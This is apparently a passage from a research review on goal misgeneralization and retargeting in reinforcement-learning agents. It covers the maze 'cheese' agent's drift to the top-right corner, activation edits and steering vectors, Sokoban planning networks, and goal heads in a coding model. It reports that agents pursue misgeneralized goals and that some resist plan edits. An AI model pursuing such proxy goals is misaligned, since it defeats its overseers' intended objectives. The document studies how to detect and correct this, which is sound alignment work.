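Empty mazes can't show whether walking distance or straight-line distance matters, because without walls the two grow together. Cheese four squares away along the diagonal is 8 steps away on foot and 5.7 squares away in a straight line. Empty mazes do provide some evidence against a reward calculation that uses the training discount. At that rate, cheese 8 steps away keeps 99% of its value, and cheese in the opposite corner, 28 steps away, keeps 97%. An agent that compared rewards this way should cross an empty maze for the cheese. However, the agent never trained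 in a maze without walls, so its behaviour there may not explain much about its behaviour in ordinary mazes.

### Habit, several goals or one rough rule?

Mini and colleagues describe the agent as pursuing several goals, with the context determining which one. The mouse's ability to find its way through mazes it has never seen supports this description, since it can't be replaying memorised turns.

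Langosco and colleagues' formal definition of goal misgeneralization also classifies such behaviour as goal-directed. It compares two explanations of a path, one in which an agent heads for some goal and one in which a "device" follows a fixed table from observations to moves. They tested the definition on computer-generated paths. It gave a probability of 0.9999 that paths leading efficiently to a goal's old location were goal-directed, and 0.07 for paths from a policy that had memorised one route and wandered at random when it started elsewhere. But the devices could observe only the type of square directly ahead. A habit of heading for the top right, based on a view of the whole maze, would produce the same efficient paths, and the definition would classify it as goal-directed.

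Newer experiments on similar agents have the same ambiguity. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to find objects such as a red cross in small mazes. Most of them then trained on a second object. The researchers tested each agent in mazes with two objects, using 276 different pairs, and gave each object a score $s$ such that

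$$P(\text{A before B}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}$$

Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the more popular object in about 90% of the remaining pairs. The agents' preferences were therefore mostly consistent, although training had not required this. After training on a second object, agents were also still somewhat drawn to the shapes and colours of the first, even when the second object didn't share them.

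These results fit the idea that an agent can collect several goals during training. They fit a collection of habits just as well, because the formula also works if $s$ is the strength of an automatic pull toward an object. Either way, it matters that some of the first object's attraction survived, because retraining on a new object adjusts the whole network, which retargeting would not do.

The third reading is that the mouse follows one rough rule, such as taking paths that lead up and to the right and turning off for cheese that is close. The mouse often stops well short of the top-right corner, and in some mazes it reaches neither the corner nor the cheese. This and its aimless moves in the middle of empty mazes make "go to the corner" a poor description of a goal. We can't tell from behaviour alone whether the pull toward cheese and the drift to the top right come from separate parts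 of the network or from the same computation.

A commenter on Grietzer's analysis thought that the agent was too weak to teach us much about smarter ones, and predicted that a stronger learning algorithm would find the cheese more than 90% of the time. A member of the team replied that the network had mastered its training task with capacity to spare, since a version with a quarter as many channels in each layer had mastered it too. The argument from Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggests that capability isn't the main issue, because a stronger learner is unlikely to lose a preference for the corner if the training mazes hardly penalise it. The commenter and the team member both expected that scattering the cheese over 25 random squares throughout the maze during training would bring the agent nearer to consistent cheese-seeking.

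The evidence best supports a contextual drive, a learned pull toward the cheese that is strong in some situations and weak in others. It doesn't establish a habit, because none of these studies included a devaluation test on the agent. Moving the cheese changes the reward's location but not its value. The studies also don't show that the agent has a planner that a habit could compete with. In the same discussion, the team member called search "very awkward to represent" in networks of this type.

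The standard devaluation test wouldn't work on this agent, because with fixed weights and no memory it can't learn that the cheese has lost its value. An experimenter would have to build the possibility of devaluation into the training. For example, the mazes could contain both cheese and water, with a coloured border showing which currently earns a reward. In most kinds of maze the border would vary, so that the agent learned to use it, but in one heavily practised kind it would always indicate cheese. After training, the experimenter would change the border to indicate water in the practised mazes. If the agent still went to the cheese there, while following the border everywhere else, it would show the pattern that psychologists call a habit.

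## Edits inside maze-solving agents: what redirects them and what does not

If the pull toward the cheese and the drift to the top right come from different parts of the maze network, a researcher should be able to change one without changing the other. Mini and colleagues tried this by editing the network's activations while it ran. They could weaken the pull toward the cheese and partly redirect it to another place in the maze, but they found no edit that removed the drift to the top right.

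### Eleven channels that track the cheese

The team examined a layer with 128 channels, about halfway through the network. Each channel is a 16-by-16 grid of activations, so the layer has 32,768 activations. The grids keep the layout of the picture because convolutional filters pass information only between neighbouring positions. At this layer, information from the top-left pixels has not yet reached most of the grid.

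When the researchers moved the cheese around a maze, a patch of positive activation moved with it in 11 of the 128 channels. In channel 55, for example, the values were around 0.6 at the cheese and around −0.2 elsewhere. When they set this whole channel to zero, the mouse's pull toward the cheese became slightly but reliably weaker, and the rest of its behaviour seemed unchanged.

Probes detect even distant cheese that barely affects the mouse's moves, so a channel may track the cheese without influencing those moves. The team therefore needed to test how the 11 channels affect behaviour.

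### Swapping activations between mazes

The researchers tested whether the 11 channels matter only because they carry the cheese's position. They ran the network on a second maze, recorded the channels' activations, pasted them into the network while it processed the first maze, and let the remaining layers run as usual. If the hypothesis is right, activations from a maze with different walls but cheese in the same place should change nothing, while activations from a maze with cheese somewhere else should make the mouse act as if the cheese had moved.

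In 200 mazes, the swap changed the most likely move at the decision square in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the second maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. Moving the real cheese would not always change the best move either, so some of the remaining 60% are not failures. The changes in the 11% may occur because the channels also carry a little information about something other than the cheese, or because mixing two mazes disturbs the network somewhat.

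Another measurement gave weaker support. The team calculated how much a swap changed the probabilities of the mouse's moves for every open square in 30 mazes, then averaged the results.

| Channels swapped | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| The 11 cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 other channels, chosen at random | 0.60% | 0.54% |

As expected, the cheese's position mattered only for the cheese-tracking channels. But if those channels carried only that information, the 0.88% should have been close to zero, and it is higher than the figure for the random channels. Mini and colleagues think they may have picked channels that have large effects in general. They also point out that an average over all squares can hide a big change at a few important ones, which is a reason to give more weight to the count at decision squares.

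After a swap, the mouse went to where the other maze's cheese had been if that spot was near the top right. If the cheese had been in the bottom right, the mouse usually ignored that spot and went to the top right instead. The mouse responds to real cheese in much the same way, so the swap seems to have about the same effect as moving the cheese itself.

### Redirecting the mouse with one activation

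The team then set a single activation in channel 55 to +5.5, at the grid position corresponding to a chosen spot in the maze, and left the other 32,767 activations unchanged. The mouse often walked to that spot and ignored the real cheese.

The value is about nine times the channel's usual peak, and the researchers tuned it by hand on one maze. The edit leaves the real cheese's signal in place. When they set the channel to −0.2 everywhere except at the chosen spot, redirection worked about as well, and the real cheese attracted the mouse slightly less.

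To compare near and far targets, they needed a score that does not fall just because a path is long. These mazes have no loops, so only one shortest path leads to each square. The score is the geometric mean of the probabilities of the correct moves along it:

$$P_{\text{path}} = \Big(\prod_{i=0}^{t-1} \pi(a_i \mid s_i)\Big)^{1/t}$$

where $t$ is the number of steps and $\pi(a_i \mid s_i)$ is the probability of the correct move at step $i$. A mouse that makes the right move 90% of the time scores 0.9 on a path of any length, although it walks a ten-step path without an error only 35% of the time.

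The researchers removed the cheese from the mazes and aimed the mouse at each square in turn. In 13×13 mazes, the average score was 0.647 when they edited only channel 55 and 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels, with a smaller value of +1.0 in each. On a single ten-step path, that difference roughly doubles the chance of walking straight to the target, from 1.3% to 2.6%. Both chances are low partly because the score excludes routes where the mouse takes a wrong turn and comes back. Using stronger values in one channel did not make up for leaving out the others.

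The edits worked much better for targets on or near the route from the start to the top-right corner. With seven of the channels edited, the score was about 0.9 for squares on that route, but below 0.3 for squares 25 steps off it. Farther out it levelled off at around 0.2, which is what a mouse would score by choosing at random among its five actions. The edit still raised the score at every distance, because the unedited mouse was even less likely to go to those squares. In some mazes the edit did not change the most likely path, which still led to the top right.

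This resembles what critics of retargeting expect, which is that an older tendency will win after an engineer moves the target. But cheese far from the top-right corner also attracts the mouse less in unedited mazes. The scores therefore can't show whether the edit fails there because the pull toward cheese is weak in that part of the maze or because a separate pull toward the corner overpowers it.

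Placing real cheese on the target square worked better than any of the edits. Mini and colleagues conclude that the network contains other cheese-seeking circuits they did not find. The edits may also have done worse partly because they were crude, since one very large number is not what the network normally computes when it processes a picture with cheese. Editing all the missing circuits as well might match the effect of real cheese, but the mouse would still go to the top right in some mazes, because it ignores even real cheese in many of them.

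### Subtracting the cheese and adding the corner

The single-activation edit needs a channel that someone has already identified. Mini and colleagues also used steering vectors, which change the whole layer and require no knowledge of what each channel does.

To compute the cheese vector for a maze, the researchers ran the network on two pictures of it, one with the cheese and one without, with the mouse at its starting square in both. The vector is the layer's activations with cheese minus its activations without. If the layer had only two activations, and they were (3, 1) with cheese and (1, 2) without, the cheese vector would be (2, −1). The researchers then subtracted the same vector from the layer's activations at every step. If the activations at a later step were (4, 0), the edit would change them to (2, 1).

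At the starting square, the subtraction gives exactly the activations that the network would have without cheese, so its success there is trivial. At other squares it might not match, because the network's response to the cheese may depend on where the mouse is. Even so, in 100 mazes, the subtraction lowered the median probability of choosing the cheese path at the decision square from 0.81 to 0.03, and the mouse mostly took the path to the top right instead. Adding random numbers of similar size made the mouse's moves incoherent, so the effect did not come from disturbing the layer in general.

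Alex Turner, who led the project, looked for a vector to strengthen the drift to the corner. Peli Grietzer had noticed that the mouse was drawn more strongly to the top right when an open path reached the very corner of the grid, so Turner made a copy of a normal maze and opened such a path in it. The top-right vector is the network's activations in the copy minus its activations in the original, again with the mouse at the start and the cheese unchanged. When he added this vector in the normal maze, the mouse went to the top-right corner, even in mazes where it usually stopped well short of it.

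The strength of the edit mattered less than one might expect. In one maze, half the vector had a minor effect and the full vector had a strong one. The mouse still behaved sensibly at five times the vector, but at twenty times it began to favour moving down and left. The vector often worked in other mazes, though one from a small maze could send the mouse to the middle of a large maze.

Each vector worked in only one direction. Adding the cheese vector did not make the mouse seek cheese more, and subtracting the top-right vector did not make it avoid the corner. Turner wrote that he did not know why. Grietzer suggested that subtracting the cheese vector hides the cheese from the later layers, while adding it makes no difference if the network already detects the cheese.

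The same idea could explain the top-right vector, although the team did not propose this. The vector comes from opening a corridor, so adding it may affect later layers as a real corridor would. A normal maze has no such corridor for subtraction to remove.

| Edit | Effect on the mouse | Equivalent change to the maze, on this explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Subtract the cheese vector | Mostly ignores the cheese | Remove cheese that is there |
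| Add the cheese vector | Little change | Add cheese where there already is some |
| Add the top-right vector | Goes to the corner more often | Open a corridor that was closed |
| Subtract the top-right vector | Little change | Close a corridor that was never open |

Further tests of the cheese vector mostly fit this account. A vector from one maze worked in another only if the cheese was within about two squares of the same position, whereas a vector for the mouse's general interest in cheese should have worked wherever the cheese was. In many mazes, though not all, subtracting the vector also produced nearly the same moves as removing the cheese from the image.

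Mini and colleagues instead hypothesize that the network tracks a priority for going to the corner and that the top-right vector raises this priority. Subtracting the vector should then have lowered the priority, but it didn't.

Turner also tried the cheese vector method on the other agents from the same series, and it worked on every agent that went out of its way for cheese. The result was hard to judge for the agent with the 2×2 training region because that agent rarely did so.

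### How separate are the two pulls?

When the researchers subtracted the cheese vector and added the top-right vector at the same time, the mouse ignored the cheese and went to the top-right corner. Neither edit interfered with the other, which is the best evidence that the cheese and the top right affect the mouse through partly separate signals, at least at the network's midpoint.

The drift to the top right also doesn't depend on cheese being visible. Trim and Grayston (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, removed the cheese from a maze and found that a network from the same series still moved up, toward the top right, with a probability above 80%. A simple preference for moving up could explain this, so they built a maze where the mouse had to choose between up and left, and only left brought it closer to the corner. It went left with a probability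 of 96%. They also considered whether the mouse might use the corner as a stop on its way to the cheese, but when they started it in the corner, it had less than a 10% chance of moving left toward the cheese. Each result comes from a single maze, so these probabilities may not be typical of other mazes.

The signals merge before the output. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy* examined the last convolutional layer of the network that Mini and colleagues had studied, and found many channels that each push the mouse in a particular direction. High activation in channel 121, for instance, pushes it up. These channels point toward the cheese when it is in its top-right training region, but often point toward the top right even when the cheese is elsewhere.

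The same channel can move the mouse toward the cheese in one maze and toward the corner in another. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy* tested whether channel 121 contributed to the mistakes, using 1,000 mazes with cheese in the bottom-right corner. The unedited mouse found the cheese in 40% of them, and the mouse with an edited channel 121 found it in 52%. The difference is too large to be chance, but the edited mouse still failed almost half the time. The information is spread over many channels, and others with similar roles remained active after the edit. In another maze, zeroing 16 important channels did not stop the mouse from going to the cheese.

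The mouse's pull toward the corner would be hard to remove with an edit in one place. Subtracting the obvious vector halfway through the network has no effect, and the channels near the output that carry the mouse to the corner are also the ones it needs to reach the cheese.

The experiments are also compatible with a single rough rule that takes the cheese's position and the maze's layout as inputs. Hiding the cheese would change one input and adding a corridor would change the other, so the two edits would combine just as well as if the network had two independent drives. To show that the drives are separate, researchers would have to find the later circuits that use each signal and disable one set without impairing the other. This is harder because some cheese circuits remain undiscovered, and some of those might also contribute to the drift toward the corner.

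### An agent that collects keys

The maze agent had only one kind of object to find, so its network never had to choose between objects. A 2026 study examined a related agent that had to choose. This agent collected up to three keys, which opened locks in a fixed order of blue, green and red, and then reached a gem. Its network had five convolutional layers instead of 15, and after about 800 million training steps the agent almost always completed the game.

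The researchers then built a cross-shaped maze with no locks and put one object in each arm, changing the positions between runs. Although the agent could have gone straight to the gem, it went to the blue key first in 93% of runs.

This looks like a habit, since the agent kept following a trained sequence after the reason for it was gone. But nothing shows that the agent had learned that keys are useless without locks, and it had little chance to, because keys came with locks in training. The overtrained mice gave better evidence of a habit overriding knowledge.

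The researchers redirected the agent by adding the same number to every activation in a layer. In the last convolutional layer, adding 4.8 made the agent take the green key first in 94% of runs. The best result for the red key in that layer was 52%, from subtracting 5.8, but adding 0.3 in an earlier layer raised this to 75%. The gem was harder still to target, with a best result of 50% from edits to the first layer and 3% from edits to the last. The researchers could not predict which number would send the agent to which target, so they tried a range of values.

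A search for channels dedicated to one object, like the cheese-tracking channels, found that the keys and the gem shared channels. When each of four objects was placed in turn at the end of a T-shaped maze, a channel's average activation rose and fell in almost the same way for all four, but at a different level for each. In the last two convolutional layers, the correlations between these patterns averaged 0.96 and 0.93.

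Strongly negative activations marked the parts of the maze that the agent still had to visit, and they rose toward zero once it had collected the object there. In one game, one channel's average activation rose from −12.6 at the start to −0.8 at the end. Adding a positive number to the whole layer therefore makes it look as though the agent has already collected something. The green key comes after the blue one, which would explain why green was easy to reach.

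On this account, the edit moved the agent one step along a sequence it already followed, without changing the sequence or giving the agent a new goal. The account doesn't explain why a negative number should lead to the red key, and the researchers were also unsure why.

Another edit redirected the agent in every run of a test in the cross maze. The researchers set the activations to zero in the regions covering three of the arms, and the agent went to the fourth. It avoided the zeroed regions wherever the researchers placed the objects. Zero is within the normal range for these channels, so this is better evidence of how the network works than the edits that used extreme values. An engineer could use this edit to choose where the agent goes, but would have to know in advance where the desired object was.

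The contrast with the cheese-tracking channels may be partly due to differences between the two games. The maze network had only one object to find, so no other object could share its channels. If the mazes had also contained water, the same 11 channels might have tracked both the cheese and the water. The maze agent is therefore not good evidence that a network will usually keep its targets in separate channels that an engineer can edit one at a time.

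### Does channel 55 hold a belief or a drive?

A commenter on the team's original post asked why they described channel 55 as part of the mouse's motivation to seek cheese, when it might only encode where the cheese is. Changing the channel would then be like telling someone that a shop has moved. The person would walk to a new address but still want the same thing.

Most of the evidence favours the commenter's reading. The channel's activity follows the cheese, swapping that activity between mazes makes the mouse act as if the cheese had moved, and the cheese vector works only for cheese in nearly the same place. Turner replied that he counted changing where the agent "thinks" the cheese is as part of changing its motivation to seek cheese. In his view, any motivation consists of mechanical steps, none of which looks like a motivation by itself. Grietzer added that the channels seem to start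 slightly different computations that encourage cheese-seeking under somewhat different conditions. For example, edits to channel 42 affected the mouse only in certain parts of the maze.

Turner's point is fair as a description of how the mouse works, but the difference matters for retargeting. An engineer who changes an agent's goal from cheese to water should have to do it only once, and the agent would then look for water in any maze. With the channel 55 edit, the engineer has to find the water in each new maze and enter its position. The commenter thought editing beliefs would not give reliable control of a capable agent with complicated plans, because nobody could predict what it would do with a false belief. Turner agreed, and said he did not consider retargeting a search practical for very advanced AI. He was more interested in learning how training shapes motivations.

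The way the team computed its vectors also makes them likely to capture beliefs. The maze agent has no memory. Poupart, Beynier and Maudet (2026), in *Policy Gradient Steering*, show why this matters with a small agent, also without memory, that can reach its goal by an upper or a lower route. At the square where the routes split, the agent receives the same observation whichever way it then goes. Its activations $h$ are therefore identical too, and the difference between an "upper" run and a "lower" run is

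$$h_{\text{upper}} - h_{\text{lower}} = h - h = 0$$

A vector computed from whole runs is nonzero, but the differences come from squares the agent reaches after it has chosen a route. The vector therefore describes the results of the choice rather than its cause. In the experiment, adding such a vector barely changed the probability of the upper route, which was 0.41 with the edit and 0.43 without it.

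Mini and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing two different pictures. Their vectors are nonzero at the starting square but contain only the network's response to a change in the picture, such as the presence of cheese. That response could include some of the pull toward the cheese as well as the cheese's position, and the method can't separate the two.

Poupart and colleagues got better results by working backwards from actions. They scored each run according to whether it took the desired route, then calculated how a small change in the activations would affect the probability of each action the agent had taken. Leaving out a correction for data from other policies, their vector is

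$$v = \text{average of } (G_t - b)\,\nabla_h \log \pi(a_t \mid o_t)$$

where $G_t$ is the score the agent earned from step $t$ onward, $b$ is a typical score, and $\nabla_h \log \pi(a_t \mid o_t)$ is the change in activations that would most increase the probability of the action $a_t$ after the observation $o_t$. Actions that led to better scores than usual add to the vector, and actions that led to worse ones subtract from it. Adding this vector raised the probability of the upper route from 0.43 to 0.82, close to the 0.86 that retraining achieved. The agent's paths became only slightly longer.

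The method controls behaviour well, but it provides even less evidence about goals than the cheese vector does. It searches for any change that makes the desired actions more likely. The change might affect a representation of the preferred route, or it might just push the agent upward at the fork. Testing only the agent's choice of route would not show which had happened.

### Redirecting an agent without a known planner

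Nobody has shown that the maze agent has the redirectable search that Wentworth's proposal assumes. The agent must compute something about which corridors lead where, but it could do this without generating and comparing several routes. Because the edits redirect a policy that may not search, their results can't show that an engineer could retarget a planner or that habits would survive the retargeting.

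*Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* set out to test a small version of the proposal in Craftax, a more demanding game in which a character gathers resources, makes tools and fights monsters. Many of the game's tasks depend on one another, which might encourage an agent to plan. The study trained a network with about 5 million weights to play it.

The study first looked for the agent's current goal in its activations. Probes on the activations predicted likely goals accurately, but probes on the game's observations alone did about as well, so the results gave no evidence that the activations stored a goal beyond what could be inferred from the observations. Steering the agent along the probes' directions did not make it pursue other goals.

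Editing the weights worked better. The study retrained copies of the agent on new rewards, such as one for killing cows, and transplanted some of the retrained weights into the original. Between 500 and 50,000 of the 5 million weights were enough for the original to do as well as the retrained copy. But each goal had its own set of weights, which required retraining to produce, and the study found no common set that could be used to give the agent an arbitrary goal. The study interprets the transplants as strengthening or weakening reflexes for particular goals, without long-term planning.

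The Craftax agent may have had a goal representation that the probes missed, since they could find only simple patterns for the goals that researchers chose to test. Still, an agent can pursue many useful ends, and change its behaviour when edited, without containing anything like a search that can be redirected. Testing whether habits survive retargeting requires a network known to plan, such as the Sokoban network in which *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) found channels that encode the agent's future moves.

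## Edits inside agents that plan: the Sokoban networks

Sokoban is a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes around a walled grid until every box is on a target square. The player can't pull boxes, so one push into a corner can make a level unsolvable. Players therefore often have to look many moves ahead before touching a box. The levels in these studies usually have four boxes and four targets in an 8×8 playing area.

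The agents use the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), a design that Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. Like the maze network, a DRC is convolutional, so its channels keep the layout of the board. It is also recurrent. It carries activations over from one move to the next, so it can store a plan. The version in most of these studies has three layers of 32 channels each and runs all three layers three times before every move. Each run is called a tick.

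In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained a network on two billion moves using only rewards, without giving it a simulator of the game or a search procedure. The network earned 10 points for finishing a level and 1 for putting a box on a target, and lost 1 for taking a box off a target and 0.1 for every move.

### Reading plans from the activations

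In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Thomas Bush and colleagues count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts under their influence. To look for plans, they trained probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Either answer could also be "never". Each probe read only the 32 activations at that square in one layer, but did far better than a probe that read the board itself. Taufeeque and colleagues trained a similar probe on their network, and it predicted at least 90% of box pushes 50 moves in advance.

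The predictions, drawn as arrows on the board, form routes from boxes to targets, and these routes change as the network computes. In one level, the first route took a box down a corridor where it would have blocked the agent's way. Within a few ticks, the network replaced this route with a longer one that worked. When the researchers added a wall across a planned route during a game, the network found a way around it over the next few moves.

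Bush and colleagues show five examples in which they removed a wall to open a shorter route. The network switched to the shorter route in three of them and kept to the long one in the other two. The researchers suspect that the network treats some routes as finished and stops searching. When it keeps to the long route, the agent is following a plan that it made a few moves earlier, not a response that it learned in training. An observer could easily mistake this for a habit, since the agent doesn't change its behavior when a better option opens.

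Extra time also improves the plans. The researchers forced the agent to stand still for five moves at the start of a level while the network kept running, which gave it 15 more ticks. Over 1,000 games, the probes' predictions of what the agent would do became steadily more accurate during these "thinking steps". In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, six thinking steps raised the share of medium-difficulty levels solved from 76.6% to 81.3%.

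### A greedy push

One mistake looks particularly like a habit. Bush and colleagues built levels in which the agent starts beside a box, with a target just behind the box at the entrance to a corridor. Pushing the box onto the target earns a point at once but seals the corridor, which has another box and target at its far end. The agent solved at least half the levels without any thinking steps when the corridor was two squares long, but needed three thinking steps to reach that rate when it was 14 squares long.

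The probes suggest that when a box is next to a target, the agent pushes it because its plan includes the push, and not because the box's position triggers a push regardless of the consequences. In the examples with long corridors, after the first three ticks, the plan included the push. During the thinking steps, the plan grew backwards from the far end of the corridor. Once it reached the entrance, the push disappeared from the plan and the agent moved the box out of the way instead.

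The researchers then tried to supply the missing part of the plan. They used 200 similar levels that the agent could not solve without thinking steps. In some runs they edited the activations so that the plan had the agent entering the corridor, and in others so that it had the box moving aside. Both edits could make the agent solve levels it otherwise failed, but each worked well only in certain layers. Where an edit worked, no separate response forced the greedy push once the plan excluded it.

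In training, the agent had already learned to partly compensate for acting too early by delaying until its plan was better. Taufeeque and colleagues noticed that it often walks in a circle at the start of a level without touching a box, even though each move lowers its score by 0.1 points. Its plans were less accurate than usual when it began to circle, and they improved faster than usual while it circled. Giving the agent six thinking steps at the start removed about 75% of these early circles.

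### Forcing the long way round

To test whether the plans control behaviour, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. In 200 of them the agent had to choose its own path to the area with the boxes, and in another 200 it had to choose a route for a box. Unedited, it took the short route. The edit used the probes' own weights. If $g$ is the set of 32 activations at a square and $w_k$ is the pattern that a probe associates with the answer $k$, such as "up" or "never", the edited activations are

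$$g' = g + \alpha\, w_k$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the edit and was 1 in the main experiment. The researchers added the pattern for "never" to every square on the short route, and the pattern for the right direction to the first square of the long one. An edit succeeded only if the agent solved the level by the long route. As a control, they added random patterns of similar size.

| Layer edited | Agent's path: probe patterns | Agent's path: random patterns | Box's route: probe patterns | Box's route: random patterns |
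|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The edits work, and the probes showed that the network's plan changed along with its behaviour. But random patterns also made the agent take the long route in about 30% of the path levels, so some of the effect may come from disturbing the activations along the short route.

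The researchers stopped adding the direction once the agent had taken the first step of the long route, or had pushed the box off its starting square, but they added "never" to the short route at every step until the level ended. When they left out the "never" part, the edits succeeded less often, and the drop was much larger for the agent's path than for the box's route. Based on this difference, they suggested that the network plans the two differently and that its path planning relies more on avoiding squares marked "never".

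In these failures, the agent may have gone back to the short route, or it may not have solved the level at all. Taufeeque and colleagues provide more direct evidence that the old preference returns. In a nearly empty level, they edited the planned direction of a box for four moves, and the agent followed the edit each time. When they stopped on the fifth move, the agent worked out a simpler route and took it. They report that this happens in most cases when they stop imposing a poor plan.

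The network's goal had not changed, so a working planner should return to the better route as soon as it can. This return to the old behaviour is therefore not evidence of a habit. It would suggest one only if the goal had changed and the agent's planner no longer favoured the old route.

Resistance to an edit can be misleading in the same way. Taufeeque and colleagues also edited plans in difficult standard levels, using the smallest change that raises a probe's score to a chosen level $\alpha$:

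$$h' = h + \frac{\max(0,\ \alpha - h\cdot p)}{\lVert p\rVert^2}\,p$$

Here $h$ is the set of activations at a square, $p$ is the probe's weights and $h \cdot p$ is the probe's score. If the score is already high enough, the edit changes nothing. Edits to a box's direction produced the intended push 49% of the time on average, and tended to fail when the push would have left the box stuck. The success rate was 82.5% when the researchers counted an edit as successful if any of the three alternative directions worked without trapping the box.

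The researchers suggest that the agent resisted the edit because they had changed only one square, while the activations at other squares still encoded the old plan. This is simpler than the other possible explanation, that the planner was rejecting bad moves. Under either explanation, an agent can resist an edit without having a habit.

### How the network builds a plan

A probe can combine channels that hold the plan with others that only correlate with it. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, a follow-up by some of the same researchers, reads the plan directly from individual channels. The researchers classified 59 of the 96 channels in the network's three layers as path channels. Of these, 20 encode where boxes will go, 10 encode where the agent will go, and 29 combine several directions. For example, a strong activation at a square in a "right" channel for boxes means that a box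 on that square will move right.

Suppose a box is on the first square of a row and its target is on the fourth. The agent must push the box right from squares 1, 2 and 3. Some of the network's kernels, the small filters that connect its channels, respond to the picture of the board. They activate the "right" channel at the box and just before the target, on squares 1 and 3. Other kernels extend the route one square at a time, forwards from the box and backwards from the target, and the two parts meet on square 2. The kernels that continue in a straight line are stronger than those that turn a corner, so a route usually turns only when something is in the way.

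When a route runs into a wall, the wall produces a negative activation. The same kernels carry this back along the route, erasing its last few squares until another direction can take over. The researchers confirmed this by making the activations at one wall positive, which sent the planned route straight through it. If a box has two possible routes, their channels suppress each other until only the stronger one stays active. Removing the connections between the channels left both routes active.

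Whether this counts as search depends on how much comparison between plans the definition requires. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues concluded, with low confidence, that the network did not search, because they could not find where it stored the value of each plan. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* argues that the strength of a route's activations roughly serves as that value. The paper calls the network a mesa-optimizer, Hubinger and colleagues' term for a trained system that itself optimizes for a goal.

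However, the network compares routes crudely. In one test, the researchers started it with two partly built routes, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each two squares short of completion, and it chose the longer one. When the longer route had three squares left to fill and the shorter one had two, it chose the shorter. The network seems to favour whichever route connects first or most strongly, which is normally the shorter one because it takes fewer ticks to build. This is a shortcut inside the planner, but of the harmless kind that Wentworth expects, since it would work equally well for targets anywhere on the board.

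### Clearing the stored plan

To check their labels, the researchers ran the network on medium-difficulty levels and erased what a group of channels had stored from the previous move. The network then recomputed those channels from the current board and the remaining channels.

| Channels cleared | Drop in solve rate |
|---|---|
| All 59 path channels | 57.6% |
| 37 path channels, chosen at random | 41.3% |
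| The 37 other channels | 10.5% |

The middle row shows that the path channels matter more even when the same number of channels is cleared. The 10.5% does not measure the contribution of habits, because although the 37 other channels hold some information for heuristics that select moves, eight mainly mark targets, eight carry the next move, and 21 have no clear meaning.

The test would also miss the simplest kind of habit, a response triggered directly by the current board. Such a response doesn't depend on information stored from the previous move, so clearing that information would leave the habit intact, whichever channels it used. The agent still solved some levels after losing its stored plan, but this doesn't show that it used habits, because the network could have built a new plan from the board before each move.

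Moving the agent's starting position by one square, or slightly changing the shape of an obstacle, sometimes changes which plan it follows, in ways unrelated to which plan is best. The cause is unexplained, but it could be learned responses to particular layouts, biases in how the routes compete, or both.

### The last stage before the move

Eight channels connect the plan to the move. Four of them, one for each direction, pick out the next move at the agent's square. The other four spread this signal across the whole board, and the final layers read it from there. The researchers edited different groups of channels at 10,000 points in games and recorded how often the edits made the agent take a different move.

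| Channels edited | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Next move, spread across the board | 99.7% |
| Next move, at the agent's square | 98.9% |
| Box and agent path channels | 88.1% |
| Box path channels only | 86.3% |
| Agent path channels only | 53.2% |

An edit counted as a success if it could produce any one of the alternative moves, so all these figures are somewhat generous. The figure for the agent's path channels is low partly because the researchers included moves where the agent was pushing a box, and these channels affect the move only when it isn't.

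The top two rows show how a habit could override a correct plan. If a learned response sent a strong enough signal for "left" to the next-move channels, the agent would go left even if every path channel pointed right. In Sokoban, that move could be impossible to undo.

Nobody has found a habit that does this in the Sokoban network. The next-move channels' known inputs are mostly the path channels, along with a signal marking the agent's position. There could be other inputs, because the researchers have only partly worked out how the network functions. These channels would be a good place to look for habits, because anything that affects the move has to pass through them or through the final layers that read them.

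### Changing the plan or changing the goal

None of these edits gave the planner a new goal. The agent was still trying to push boxes onto targets, whether an edit sent it on the long route or changed its next move. Nobody has yet measured which habits survive a change of goal in a network known to plan. *Pacing Outside the Box* (2024), a summary of the 2024 study by the organisation behind it, describes modifying a network's goals as part of a longer-term research agenda.

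The mechanism suggests a way to run such a test. The network has no obvious place where it stores its goal, but part of the goal seems to be in the kernels that start a route wherever the picture shows a target. An engineer might change these kernels so that routes start from another kind of square, then read the path channels to see whether the network plans to push boxes there. If the plan is good but the network makes a different move, that would point to a habit. A poor plan would point to a stale shortcut, as in the Stockfish example. The lever experiments can't distinguish these two failures because nobody can read a rat's plan.

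An experiment on a language model comes closer to changing a goal. In *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) gave a 32-billion-parameter coding model prompts that listed several small programming tasks, such as checking a list of words for palindromes. They filled in the code for the first tasks and studied how the model chose the next one. They identified a set of attention heads, which they called "goal heads", whose output encodes the upcoming task. Attention heads are the components that bring information from earlier text to the point where the model is writing.

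The researchers then made 250 of these heads read the task list from a different prompt, while the other heads still read the original. The model wrote code for the substituted task about 94% of the time, even when the two prompts used different programming languages, so it wasn't just copying code from the other prompt. Unlike the channel 55 edit in the maze network, this one changed the model's task, and the model worked out how to do it.

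Another edit changed the heads' information about progress to indicate that the model had finished a task it had not yet done. The model then skipped to the following task in about 57% of cases, compared with about 3% when the researchers edited random heads. Like the green-key edit, this edit moves the model along its list without giving it a new goal.

The 94% figure doesn't show how strongly habits resist retargeting, because the original task was only an instruction in the prompt and the experiment hadn't trained the model to favour it over the substitute. A closer test would train the model to reliably do one task in response to a certain cue, then swap in a different task when the cue appeared.

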